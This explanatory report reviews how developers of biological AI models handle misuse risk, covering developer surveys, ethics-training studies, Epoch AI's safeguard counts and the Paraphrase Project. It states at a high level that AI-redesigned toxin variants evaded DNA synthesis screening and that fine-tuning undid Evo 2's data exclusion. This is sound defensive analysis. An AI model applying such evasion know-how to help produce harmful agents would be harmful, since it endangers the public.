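Only one survey of a community that builds biological AI models appears to have been published. Curtis and colleagues ran it for their December 2024 comment to the US AI Safety Institute. They displayed a QR code on an auditorium screen at Rosetta Commons' European conference in November, then posted the survey in an online chat space open to all members. It took about two minutes, and respondents could remain anonymous. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question whose results were published. About three-quarters of the responses came during the conference, so most respondents were from Europe.

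Most respondents were at least moderately familiar with the idea of biosecurity, and about half had come across at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. Opinions varied widely on whether security concerns can ever justify limiting access to protein-design tools. Most respondents also doubted the reasons developers had given for past restrictions, so some probably accept restrictions in principle but distrust the companies that have imposed them.

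Curtis and colleagues also asked how respondents had evaluated biosecurity in their own work. Some had checked individual proteins, for example by predicting whether a design would be toxic or provoke an immune reaction, but nobody described assessing a model. This makes the respondents' confidence in judging their own research less reassuring. A scientist may be able to judge one protein, but someone who releases a design model also has to consider what other people will use it to make. However, Curtis and colleagues caution that many respondents may have used these models rather than developed them.

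Curtis and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers lack the time, incentives or interest to help write policy on biological models, and that the non-profit organisations that often do so instead may not represent them. They suggested that federal agencies offer standard evaluation toolkits and expert advice to researchers who are still planning a model. They also suggested regular workshops where researchers from different institutions could compare common problems.

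There seems to be no later survey of these developers. For its 2024 report on safeguards, NTI interviewed more than 20 experts, including developers of biological design tools, and Carter and Butchello later conducted interviews for the access framework. Interviews can show why a developer finds a login system hard to maintain, but interviews with a few dozen selected experts cannot show how common the problem is. In June 2026 Rosetta Commons wrote that many scientists think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, but gave no figures.

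### What self-selected samples can show

Respondents to the Rosetta survey chose to take part, and nobody knows how they differed from people who ignored the invitation. Suppose 500 people saw the invitation and 54 answered, 30 of whom favoured some restrictions. Because the views of the other 446 would be unknown, support in the whole group could be anywhere from 6 to 95 percent. A random sample of 54 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. People who scan a QR code about biosecurity may be unusually worried about misuse, which would raise the measured support for restrictions, or unusually annoyed by restrictions, which would lower it.

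Such a survey can still show that some developers hold a view. The Rosetta results refute the claims that all protein designers reject access restrictions and that none of them has heard of biosecurity. They cannot show what most developers believe, and recruiting more volunteers would not fix that. A better survey would start with a list of people who had published biological AI models, invite a random selection and follow up with those who did not reply.

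Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, came closer to this in a study of life scientists at one US university. They emailed 347 people in early 2022 and received 183 responses (53 percent). After removing people who rushed or failed attention checks, they analysed responses from 127 people, all of whom worked directly with DNA or RNA in cells, organisms or viruses. Greene and colleagues asked them how often they considered a given risk, and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it. To keep the survey short, they randomly assigned most participants to questions about one of three risks.

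| | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse of materials | Release of dangerous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had formal training on the risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Felt unofficially responsible for considering it | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Faculty who met their own standard | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Other staff and students who met their own standard | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

The groups are small, but the first two rows differ greatly. Nearly everyone felt responsible for information that others might misuse, but hardly anyone had been trained to handle it. This risk is also the most similar to that of publishing a model. Only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks. Participants also expected information risks to become harder to address as a project went on, rating the burden on a five-point scale at an average of 2.39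 during design and 3.29 during writing and publication. That supports Carter and Butchello's advice to assess a model before training it.

Greene and colleagues argue that people who ignored the survey were probably busier or less interested in risk than those who answered, so the real situation is unlikely to be much better than the survey results. The argument is reasonable for the findings about neglect, but one university cannot represent all life scientists.

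Other studies found that few scientists knew much about misuse. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research with that result from countries including Britain, Argentina, Kenya and Ukraine. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that scientists in Switzerland who worked with dangerous pathogens discussed misuse regularly, but participants thought awareness was low in most other fields, even among biosafety officers and managers. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, describe teaching on the subject as fragmented. Protein designers could easily miss this teaching, because many work only on computers and never handle a pathogen.

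### Knowledge, awareness and behaviour

A lack of training does not prove that training would change what scientists do. Knowledge is the easiest effect of training to measure. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* describes a programme for veterinary laboratories in Thailand in which staff took the same test before and after a workshop. Part of the test was to define biosafety and biosecurity in their own words. A higher score can reflect learning or just familiarity with the questions, and someone who can define biosecurity may still order DNA from a company that does no screening.

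Better decisions in a classroom exercise are closer to actual conduct but may not carry over to everyday work. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) compared a revised course in research ethics with the existing one. People who took the revised course scored higher on professional decision-making, and those with low initial scores kept their gains six months later. The researchers also tested an extra step meant to help participants apply the skills at work. Most of those interviewed liked it, but it did not increase how often participants said they used the skills.

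Training for whole research teams has produced similar results. In *Research integrity in practice*, participants who had discussed ethical dilemmas with their teams often said they had become more aware of research integrity. Only one described a concrete change in research practice, a decision to conduct fewer interviews, partly to avoid collecting unnecessary data.

The most informative studies tested discussions inside working laboratories. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues randomly assigned science and engineering laboratories to a training programme or a control group. Four months after the training, members of the trained laboratories reported better discussions of ethics and a stronger sense that these discussions mattered to their work. But the researchers did not examine whether the laboratories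 changed their practices.

Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, addressed that gap in a study of 107 people in 19 laboratories at the University of Illinois. Each laboratory, including its head, spent about 90 minutes discussing how it managed data. A facilitator asked questions but gave no advice. The study had no control group, so the researchers compared the changes in these laboratories with those in the control group from the earlier trial.

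The estimated improvement was at least one standard deviation on most of the attitudes measured, which is very large for a single discussion. Members found ethics more relevant to their work and better understood the reasons for having a data management plan. Yet of the 12 laboratories that supplied their written plans from before and after the discussion, nine had not changed them and only one had made a substantive change.

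However, a written plan is an imperfect measure of behaviour. In interviews more than a year later, one laboratory head described better systems for sharing equipment and storing data, and another had introduced shared spreadsheets instead of rewriting the plan. Only nine people gave interviews, so the study cannot show how common such changes were. The laboratories were also unusually willing to take part, since only 2 percent of the 968 laboratory heads the university invited joined the study with their teams.

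These results suggest that a course or discussion can make scientists more knowledgeable and attentive, but they provide little evidence that it changes what scientists do. For biological AI models, the equivalent of the written plan would be a risk assessment or a release decision. A developer might leave a workshop much more aware of misuse and still publish the model as planned.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

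A professional code is cheaper than a workshop and can reach everyone in a field. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. They told 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company.

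The researchers randomly assigned 29 students and 49 professionals to read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. The other 34 students and 56 professionals learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them based on programmers' questions in an online forum. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

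McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who saw the code and those who did not, among either students or professionals. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. Only six of the 56 professionals in the control group would have copied company data to a personal drive so that they could work at home, compared with five of the 49 who saw the code. Other dilemmas left plenty of room, including one about software designed to cheat a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code would have built the software, as would 21 of the 56 who did not.

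The experiment was too small to rule out that the code modestly reduced cheating among professionals. With the code, 43 percent would have built the cheating software, compared with 38 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a 13-point reduction to a 24-point increase. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, which made the two groups more alike. And participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing an order had no consequences.

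Knowing about a real scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would have built the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to do so. However, McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who followed such news may already have been more cautious.

The experiment was a variation on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. The wider record is mixed, because McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code of ethics. No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with software developers.

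The results apply best to broad statements of principle. For example, *Guiding Ethical Principles in Engineering Biology Research* (2021) includes principles on weighing benefits against harms and on sharing research. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could cite either principle. The protein designers' commitments are somewhat more specific, and signatories chose to adopt them, whereas McNamara's participants received a code from an imaginary employer. A public promise might have more effect, but the experiment did not test one.

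The experiment is less relevant to practical guidance such as NTI's access framework. Developers who consult the framework learn which users to check and how, which could help those who want to be careful but do not know what to do. Greene and colleagues found many such people among life scientists, and favour quick checklists, such as the Dutch government biosecurity office's Dual-Use Quickscan, because most projects would pass easily and only a few would need closer attention.

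### A trial with developers of biological models

A randomised trial could test practical guidance. Researchers would recruit laboratories that had funding to build a biological AI model but had not begun training it. They would assign whole laboratories to each group, since colleagues who share an office would also share the materials. Both groups would receive a statement of general principles. One group would also receive a short risk worksheet, several worked cases, a 90-minute discussion that included the head of the laboratory, and the name of a biosecurity specialist to call.

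The main outcome would be whether each laboratory completed an adequate risk assessment before releasing its model. Two specialists who did not know which group the laboratory was in would judge whether the assessment identified plausible misuses of that model and gave reasons for the release decision. A standard sentence acknowledging dual-use risk would not count, because anyone can copy one from a template. The researchers would also record the steps each laboratory took, such as excluding data, testing the model or limiting access.

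More restrictions would not necessarily mean a better result. A laboratory might put a harmless model behind a login because the training had frightened its members. The researchers should therefore measure delays, costs and refused requests for access as well. They could also ask both groups to sort the same six invented models into NTI's risk levels and compare their answers with an expert panel's. This would help show whether developers can apply the levels consistently.

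If one in ten laboratories would write an adequate assessment without the training and three in ten would with it, the trial would need about 60 laboratories in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the recruitment rate in the Illinois study, finding 120 willing laboratories would take more than 6,000 invitations, which may exceed the number of laboratories that build such models. A large research funder, or several together, could recruit more easily by making the trial part of a grant programme. Half the grant holders would receive the training at the start and the rest after the trial.

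The researchers would have to follow the laboratories for perhaps two years, until most had released a model or abandoned the project. They should publish their chosen outcomes and analysis plan in advance, and count every laboratory in its assigned group even if it ignored the materials. Otherwise the training could look effective only because the most conscientious laboratories used the materials. The trial could show whether developers who received practical help made different decisions about real models, but not whether the guidance prevented an attack, because attacks are far too rare.

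## What published models show about developers' practice

A trial of practical guidance would take years. In the meantime, researchers can study developers' behaviour through the papers that introduce new models, since teams that assess a model's risks or limit its use often say so when they publish. The largest such study is *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, six months after the protein designers published their commitments. Very few of the developers described any precaution against misuse.

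### From 34,000 search results to 1,196 models

Epoch AI searched two large indexes of academic papers and ChemRxiv, a site for chemistry preprints. It looked for models in nine categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and research agents, and added frontier language models to the general-purpose category. The search produced about 34,000 results. Epoch AI used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper's relevance "yes", "no" or "maybe" from its title and abstract. It kept the "maybe" papers, because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an irrelevant one, and then repeated the filtering on full texts. Its software could not retrieve 643 papers. Staff downloaded 478 of these by hand and left out the rest, which they would have had to buy individually.

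Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then extracted details of each biological AI model and supplied quotations from the paper as evidence. Epoch AI gave it strict rules for what counted as a precaution. A risk assessment had to involve formal threat analysis or consultation with experts before release. A capability evaluation had to test for misuse, so ordinary accuracy tests did not count. If developers wrote only that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, Gemini was to record a justification but no safeguard.

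Researchers checked by hand every entry that listed a safeguard. They also reviewed all the details of 72 "notable" models, which qualified through many citations, publication in *Nature* or *Science*, or a prominent developer, among other criteria. For the other entries, they relied on Gemini's finding that the paper described no safeguard. These checks remove safeguards that Gemini reported by mistake but don't catch most of those it missed, so the published rate is more likely to be too low than too high. Gemini's instructions also covered access separately and did not list user vetting as a safeguard, so Gemini could have missed a team whose only precaution was vetting users.

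A larger limitation is that the database covers only documented practice, and nobody knows how much goes undocumented. A team might consult a virologist, decide that its model is harmless and never mention the conversation. Drug companies may also build models that they never describe publicly.

### Thirty-eight models with safeguards

Developers had documented a risk assessment for 2.5 percent of the models, a capability evaluation for 2.3 percent and a safeguard for 3.2 percent. Most of these were for frontier language models, 95 percent of which had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models.

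Epoch AI published percentages without most of the underlying counts. The counts below are inferred from those rounded percentages, which are precise enough to reconstruct them. The figures on safeguards all fit a database with 22 frontier language models, 21 of them with safeguards, and 1,174 other models, 17 of them with safeguards.

| Documented practice | Share of all models | Implied number of models | Frontier language models | All others |
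|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.5% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Capability evaluation | 2.3% | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 | 17 |

Safeguards were somewhat more common on prominent biological models than on obscure ones. Epoch AI found them on 25 of the 72 notable models, or 35 percent. If all 22 frontier language models were on the notable list, about four of the other 50 notable models had safeguards, or 8 percent. Among the remaining 1,124 models, the rate was about 1 percent.

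The two groups also used different safeguards. Nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards filtered requests or answers during use, and 62 percent restricted access. Of the 17 others, about 11 had safety techniques applied after training, one filtered requests or outputs, and six had hazardous sequences filtered out of their training data. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are among those six.

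The 11 models with post-training techniques are surprising because the Frontier Model Forum wrote in July 2025 that training biological models to refuse requests existed only in theory. The database also includes research agents, such as Google's AI Co-Scientist, which run on a language model that can refuse, and this probably explains the discrepancy. If several of the 11 are agents, fewer than 17 protein, genome and molecule models have a safeguard.

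Epoch AI did not examine whether any of the safeguards work. Hanke, Rath and colleagues write in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) that developers of biological models generally choose safeguards case by case, without outside testing. Some safeguards are also easy to undo. Chan and colleagues describe a team that got around Evo 2's data exclusion by fine-tuning the model on 110 viruses that infect humans, although the resulting ability was modest.

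### Universities, open code and shared foundations

Universities produced the great majority of the models, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies were much more prominent among the notable models, partly because those include the frontier language models. Epoch AI had information about the developer's organisation for only 72 percent of entries, but the pattern is strong enough to hold despite the missing data.

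Most developers released at least part of their work. About 58 percent published the code needed to run the model, 46 percent the training data, 28 percent the training code and 23 percent the weights. The figure for weights makes the field look more closed than it is, because Gemini recorded open weights only when the paper explicitly mentioned them. Most of the models are also small by current standards, so rebuilding one from published code and data may not take much computing power.

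About one in five of the models (253) were fine-tuned versions of an existing model. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a protein language model, with 58 models built on it. ProtBERT had 15, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 had seven each. Epoch AI concludes that many models are built on a small number of existing ones. This is true of ESM-2, but all four together account for only about a third of the fine-tuned models, so the rest are spread across many other starting points.

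The developers of a popular base model still have unusual influence. If they leave out viral data, every team that builds on the model starts without it and has to work to add it back. It is too late to leave viral data out of ESM-2, so this influence now lies with the developers of whatever model replaces it.

### Why the 2025 count does not give a trend

*Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described an Epoch AI dataset of more than 360 biological models, fewer than 3 percent of which had safeguards. Comparing this with the 2026 figure of 3.2 percent might suggest that practice had barely changed or had slightly improved.

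The two datasets contain different kinds of model. In 2025 Epoch AI gave priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. In 2026 it also tried to cover lesser-known models, and it added frontier language models. Villalobos and Atanasov observed that the most capable biological models tend to have more safeguards, so adding lesser-known ones lowers the share of models with safeguards, while adding frontier language models raises it because almost all of them have safeguards. Removing the 22 frontier language models, less than 2 percent of the 2026 database, cuts that share from 3.2 to 1.4 percent with no change in what developers do.

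The definitions also changed. Villalobos and Atanasov counted risk evaluations as safeguards, whereas the 2026 database has separate figures for the two.

Other publications have cited these figures without such details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a finding that 3 percent of 375 biological tools had safeguards, apparently from the 2025 dataset. Hanke and colleagues cite a rate below 1.5 percent among more than 1,100 models, which matches the 2026 database when its frontier language models are excluded. A reader comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that developers had become half as careful in a year. Measuring a real change would require applying the 2026 search and extraction rules to papers from before September 2024.

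### How many models need a safeguard?

A low overall rate of safeguards is not necessarily a failure, because a model that predicts which enzyme will break down a plastic may need none. Judging developers' practice requires some measure of which models are dangerous. The most systematic attempt to measure this is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025.

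For the *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories through literature searches, expert suggestions and a further targeted search. The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 for detailed assessment, aiming for a spread of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. Assessors judged what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how available it was, then combined these judgements into a composite score.

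RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 were amber and called for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

The 57 tools were among the most advanced available, so the share of dangerous ones among all biological models is probably much lower than the 23 percent that were red. Hanke and colleagues, citing the Index, write that most biological models developed so far pose no substantial risk. The meaning of Epoch AI's count depends heavily on how much lower the share is. If 5 percent of the 1,174 models outside the frontier group needed a safeguard, or about 59 models, 42 of them would lack one even if all 17 models with safeguards were in that group. If only 1 percent needed one, or about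 12 models, the 17 could in principle include them all.

The Index makes the second possibility hard to believe, because developers had made eight of the 13 red tools fully open source, and users can remove most safeguards from such tools. But that share, often quoted as 61.5 percent, partly reflects how the Index scores tools. Availability is part of the composite score, so an open tool is more likely to be red than an equally capable closed one. Open tools would be overrepresented in the red group even if developers of dangerous models were unusually cautious.

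If risk assessment regularly shaped release decisions, developers would show a strong tendency to restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly. Chan and colleagues report that the Index team found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible it was. With 57 tools, the team could easily have missed a weak tendency, but it should have been able to detect a strong one.

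Outsiders cannot calculate the most useful figure, which would be the share of red tools that have safeguards. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Index does not name the 57 tools, probably to avoid giving attackers a list of tools to use. Epoch AI removes the safeguard data from its public database for similar reasons, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. Epoch AI and the Index's creators could match their records privately and publish only the result. They have already worked together, since Epoch AI adapted the Index's categories and began with search terms from its creators.

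Another approach would be to use models' stated purpose and training data to identify which ones need scrutiny. Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing, before development, any model that its developers can reasonably expect to have a dangerous capability or that will be trained on sensitive pathogen data. Many biological models have one purpose from the start. EVEScape's developers, for instance, built it to predict viral mutations that evade immunity. Reviewers could apply both criteria to papers already in Epoch AI's database. The 38 models trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, would be a sensible place to start.

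RAND is also developing a calculator that developers could use to estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and release plans, and to get suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator could still help a small laboratory learn that its model is among the minority that need attention.

### What developers write when a form asks about safeguards

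Some papers may not discuss safeguards because nobody asked about them. NeurIPS conference authors, however, complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They answer yes, no or not applicable ("N/A") and add a short justification. According to the guidelines, "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks.

Two papers from 2026 show the answers this can produce. In *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence–structure co-design*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) coordinate existing models to design proteins, DNA and RNA that bind to chosen targets. They answered "N/A" because they were not releasing a new pretrained model or a scraped dataset and had evaluated the designs only by computer. They added that any code they released would come with a notice calling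 for expert review and biosafety screening before experiments. They acknowledged, however, under the checklist's question on broader impacts, that such methods may have dual-use implications.

Maus, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design*, use a team of language-model agents to design drug-like molecules and peptides that kill bacteria. Some of the peptides worked against drug-resistant bacteria in laboratory tests. The researchers also answered "N/A", adding one sentence to say that the paper releases no data or models "with potential societal concerns".

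Both answers are defensible because antibacterial peptides are a public good and neither team was publishing new weights. But the question covers the release of models and data, with language models, image generators and scraped datasets as its examples. A system that makes existing models more useful can add capability even if no weights are released, which is the problem the Frontier Model Forum raised about agents. The wording lets teams building such systems answer "N/A" without considering what their method adds.

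The two papers are examples and cannot show how common such answers are. A researcher could find out by collecting the checklists from every biological design paper at the conference over several years. Under its rules, Epoch AI would probably record Liu and colleagues as acknowledging risk without describing a safeguard, and it would be useful to know how many others did the same. A better question might be what the system would let a user do that existing tools would not, and whom the authors had consulted about it, because "N/A" would be a much harder answer to give.

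### Why partial adoption may achieve little

Even if many more developers adopted safeguards, attackers could look for the ones who had not. Suppose 20 published models would all be equally useful for the same harmful task, and each has a 95 percent chance of carrying an effective safeguard. If the developers decide independently, the chance that all 20 are guarded is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

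0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At least one model is unguarded 64 percent of the time, and an attacker needs only one. More generally, if each of *n* models has probability *p* of being guarded, the chance that all of them are guarded is *p*ⁿ.

| Interchangeable models | All guarded if each has an 80% chance | If each has a 95% chance | If each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
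| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |

To be 95 percent sure that all 20 had safeguards, each developer would need to be 99.7 percent reliable. The current rate for biological models is 1.4 percent, and voluntary schemes are unlikely to raise it close to 99.7 percent.

The calculation's conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the models are interchangeable. This is reasonable for common tasks, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but it is wrong when one model is clearly ahead, because an attacker who has to use the second-best model may fail. In that case, a safeguard on the leading model matters a great deal, even if no other developer adopts one. The benefit lasts until another team publishes a model that is just as good.

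Another assumption is that developers decide independently. If one funder paid for all 20 models and required safeguards, either all of the models or none would tend to have them. A 95 percent chance that the funder enforced its rule would then give close to a 95 percent chance that every model had safeguards. A journal or a model-hosting site could have the same effect. This is an argument for having institutions that many developers rely on set conditions, even if those conditions are no stricter than what a careful laboratory would do voluntarily.

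The attacker in the calculation also knows about every model and can use any of them. Real attackers may never hear of an obscure model, or may fail to get its code running, so guarding the well-known models would stop some of them. AI agents that run tools for their users are weakening this protection. But the calculation also treats each safeguard as perfect. If determined users can remove one in ten, the odds are worse than those in the table.

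An attacker who finds an unguarded model still has to make the agent and get it to work, so the chance of finding such a model is not the chance of an attack. But safeguards at the next step can fail in the same way, since someone whose DNA order is refused by 19 companies needs only a twentieth that does not screen.

Voluntary safeguards are therefore most valuable on the few models with rare abilities. When dozens of open models already offer a capability, one more developer's safeguards do almost nothing to limit what an attacker can do, although they may set an example that a funder or journal later turns into a rule.

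### Did signing the commitments change anything?

None of these counts separates signatories of the protein designers' commitments from other developers, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The low overall rate shows that documented risk assessment did not become normal in the two years after the statement. It does not measure the signatories' own practice, since they may have written a small fraction of the 1,196 papers.

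A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead, because some signatories, such as Evo's developers, were already taking precautions before the statement appeared.

A better study would follow the same developers over time. The list of signatories is public, and Epoch AI's database records each paper's authors and organisations. A researcher could match the names, checking common ones by hand, and treat a model as a signatory's only if the project's leader had signed, because counting any paper with one signatory among 30 authors would make the comparison less clear. Each signatory's models could then be paired with other developers' models of the same type, from the same year and the same kind of institution.

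The researcher would also need models from before March 2024, annotated under the same rules. If signatories had documented risk assessments for 4 percent of their models before the statement and 10 percent afterwards, while other developers went from 1 to 2 percent, the signatories' rate would have risen by five percentage points more. That would be some evidence that the statement had an effect, provided both groups' rates had been changing at a similar pace before it. People also signed at different times over more than a year, so the researcher could check whether each person's practice changed after signing or had already begun to change.

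Signatories are hard to compare with other developers, mainly because so few precautions are documented. Outside the frontier language models, developers documented risk assessments for only about 12 of 1,174 models. At that rate, 100 models led by signatories would include about one assessment, and finding two or three could easily be chance. A study of published papers could detect a very large effect of signing, but it would probably miss a modest one.

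Signing might also change what people write more than what they do. A signatory may feel obliged to mention a conversation with a biosecurity expert that another scientist would leave out. The researcher should therefore ask both signatories and non-signatories whether they assessed their models before release, and request the documents, in confidence if necessary. The statement may also have influenced people who read it but never signed, which would make the two groups look more alike and hide part of its effect.

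## Experiments that developers ran together

Two collaborations have produced their own measurements, which are useful because counts of published precautions cannot show what developers achieve by working together. In one, Microsoft and several companies that make or screen synthetic DNA found and repaired a weakness in screening software. In the other, the Frontier Model Forum helped fund a laboratory trial of whether language models make novices better at practical biology.

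### A flaw in DNA screening

While preparing for the October 2023 summit on protein design in Seattle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wanted a concrete example to show the guests. He asked a colleague, the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann, whether freely available design models could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software would no longer recognise it. Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, and two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening software. Horvitz says in a Microsoft podcast that the variants passed the screening.

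A US government biosecurity official read the first write-up at the workshop and advised against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025). The team decided to treat the problem as a "zero day", the computer-security term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Security researchers who find one usually tell the software's makers privately and publish once a fix is available. Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such cases, and the team organised itself like a computer emergency response team.

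Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* lists twelve contributors from eight organisations: two DNA makers, three developers of screening software (RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid), Microsoft, the University of Birmingham, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Several of the companies compete with one another. The contributors had to decide who else they could safely tell, and reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included.

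According to Wittmann, the major screening platforms had a fix for the ricin variants within a week or two. But a fix for one toxin might not work for others, so the team repeated the exercise with 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports about 76,000 variants. The software developers then updated their products and ran the tests again.

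Around July 2024, after ten months of confidential work, the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and the repair at the same time, and explained where to get the updated software. The consortium is a trade group through which more than 40 companies and other organisations in ten countries agree on how to screen orders. The team took far longer to decide what to publish than to fix the software. A preprint came out in December 2024, and *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) presented the peer-reviewed results in *Science* in October 2025.

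### Detection before and after the updates

The team tested four screening tools. At first, two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the variants, according to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Developers updated three of the four. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool had flagged only about 23 percent of the variants, and that average detection after the updates was 72 percent. Comparing these figures exaggerates the improvement, because the first is for a single weak tool and the second is an average that includes the tools that already did fairly well.

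In the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that the updated tools detected an average of 97 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein. The 72 percent figure appears to cover all the variants, including many that probably would not fold correctly. Missing those matters less because a protein that does not work is not a threat. The 97 percent figure is therefore the better measure of protection, provided the predictions are right about which variants would work.

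Nobody had tested in a laboratory whether toxins redesigned by AI to escape detection would still work, and making working toxins would have been dangerous. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins. They found that a redesigned protein could lose its original function even when its predicted structure was nearly unchanged. They concluded that design tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein to escape detection and still work, and that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money.

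This suggests that the original flaw was less dangerous than the first detection rates implied. But an attacker might need only one design that works, so even an unreliable method can be a threat. Harmless proteins may also respond differently to redesign than toxins do.

The team later put the updated software through a harder test, reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, which would delay honest customers' orders. Newer versions of both did better.

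The harder test was still fairly easy, because the hazardous designs came from the original project and the researchers used only those that at least three of the four tools had already flagged. The results are therefore little guide to how well the tools would detect designs from newer AI models. James Diggans of Twist wanted studies like the first one every six months, because the design tools used in that study were already two years old when *Science* published the paper. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design models improve, and software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does is not ready for use.

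### Who installed the update?

The published detection rates describe software, which benefits a DNA maker only if the company installs it. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the patches "have now been adopted globally". Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says instead that the patch was "distributed globally" to DNA synthesis companies. Distribution is much easier to confirm than adoption, and neither page gives the share of companies that use the new versions.

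A company could have received the update but delayed installing it, or set it to flag fewer orders to avoid annoying customers. Companies outside the trade group may not have heard about it until the preprint appeared, and some may not screen orders at all. The published results identify the tools only by number, so a DNA maker reading them cannot tell which product to buy. Wittmann and colleagues note that the tools' uneven performance is a risk for companies choosing between them.

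The project is good evidence that the software can be repaired, but weak evidence about how much of the market the repair protects. An independent body could find out by sending harmless test orders to a random sample of DNA makers and publishing the share that responded correctly.

### Sensitive data for vetted researchers

The team left some details out of the paper it submitted to *Science* and explained why, but the peer reviewers wanted to see them. Government officials and biosecurity specialists had already given the team conflicting advice, with some favouring full disclosure so that people could build defences and others thinking the details should never be released.

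The team's answer was to publish most of the work and have IBBIS control access to the rest. The authors asked of each item how much it would help someone who already had the public tools, and withheld only what seemed to add something. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS describes three levels of restricted material in the podcast:

- the variant sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught
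- the computer code that produced them

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian says that the committee looks mainly for reasons to exclude people and expects to approve most requests. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why, and rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. IBBIS based much of this process on the checks that DNA makers run on their customers, as Carter and Butchello did with their framework for access to models.

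Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material once it is no longer hazardous, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the costs permanently. Horvitz believes the arrangement marked the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed graded access to hazardous information.

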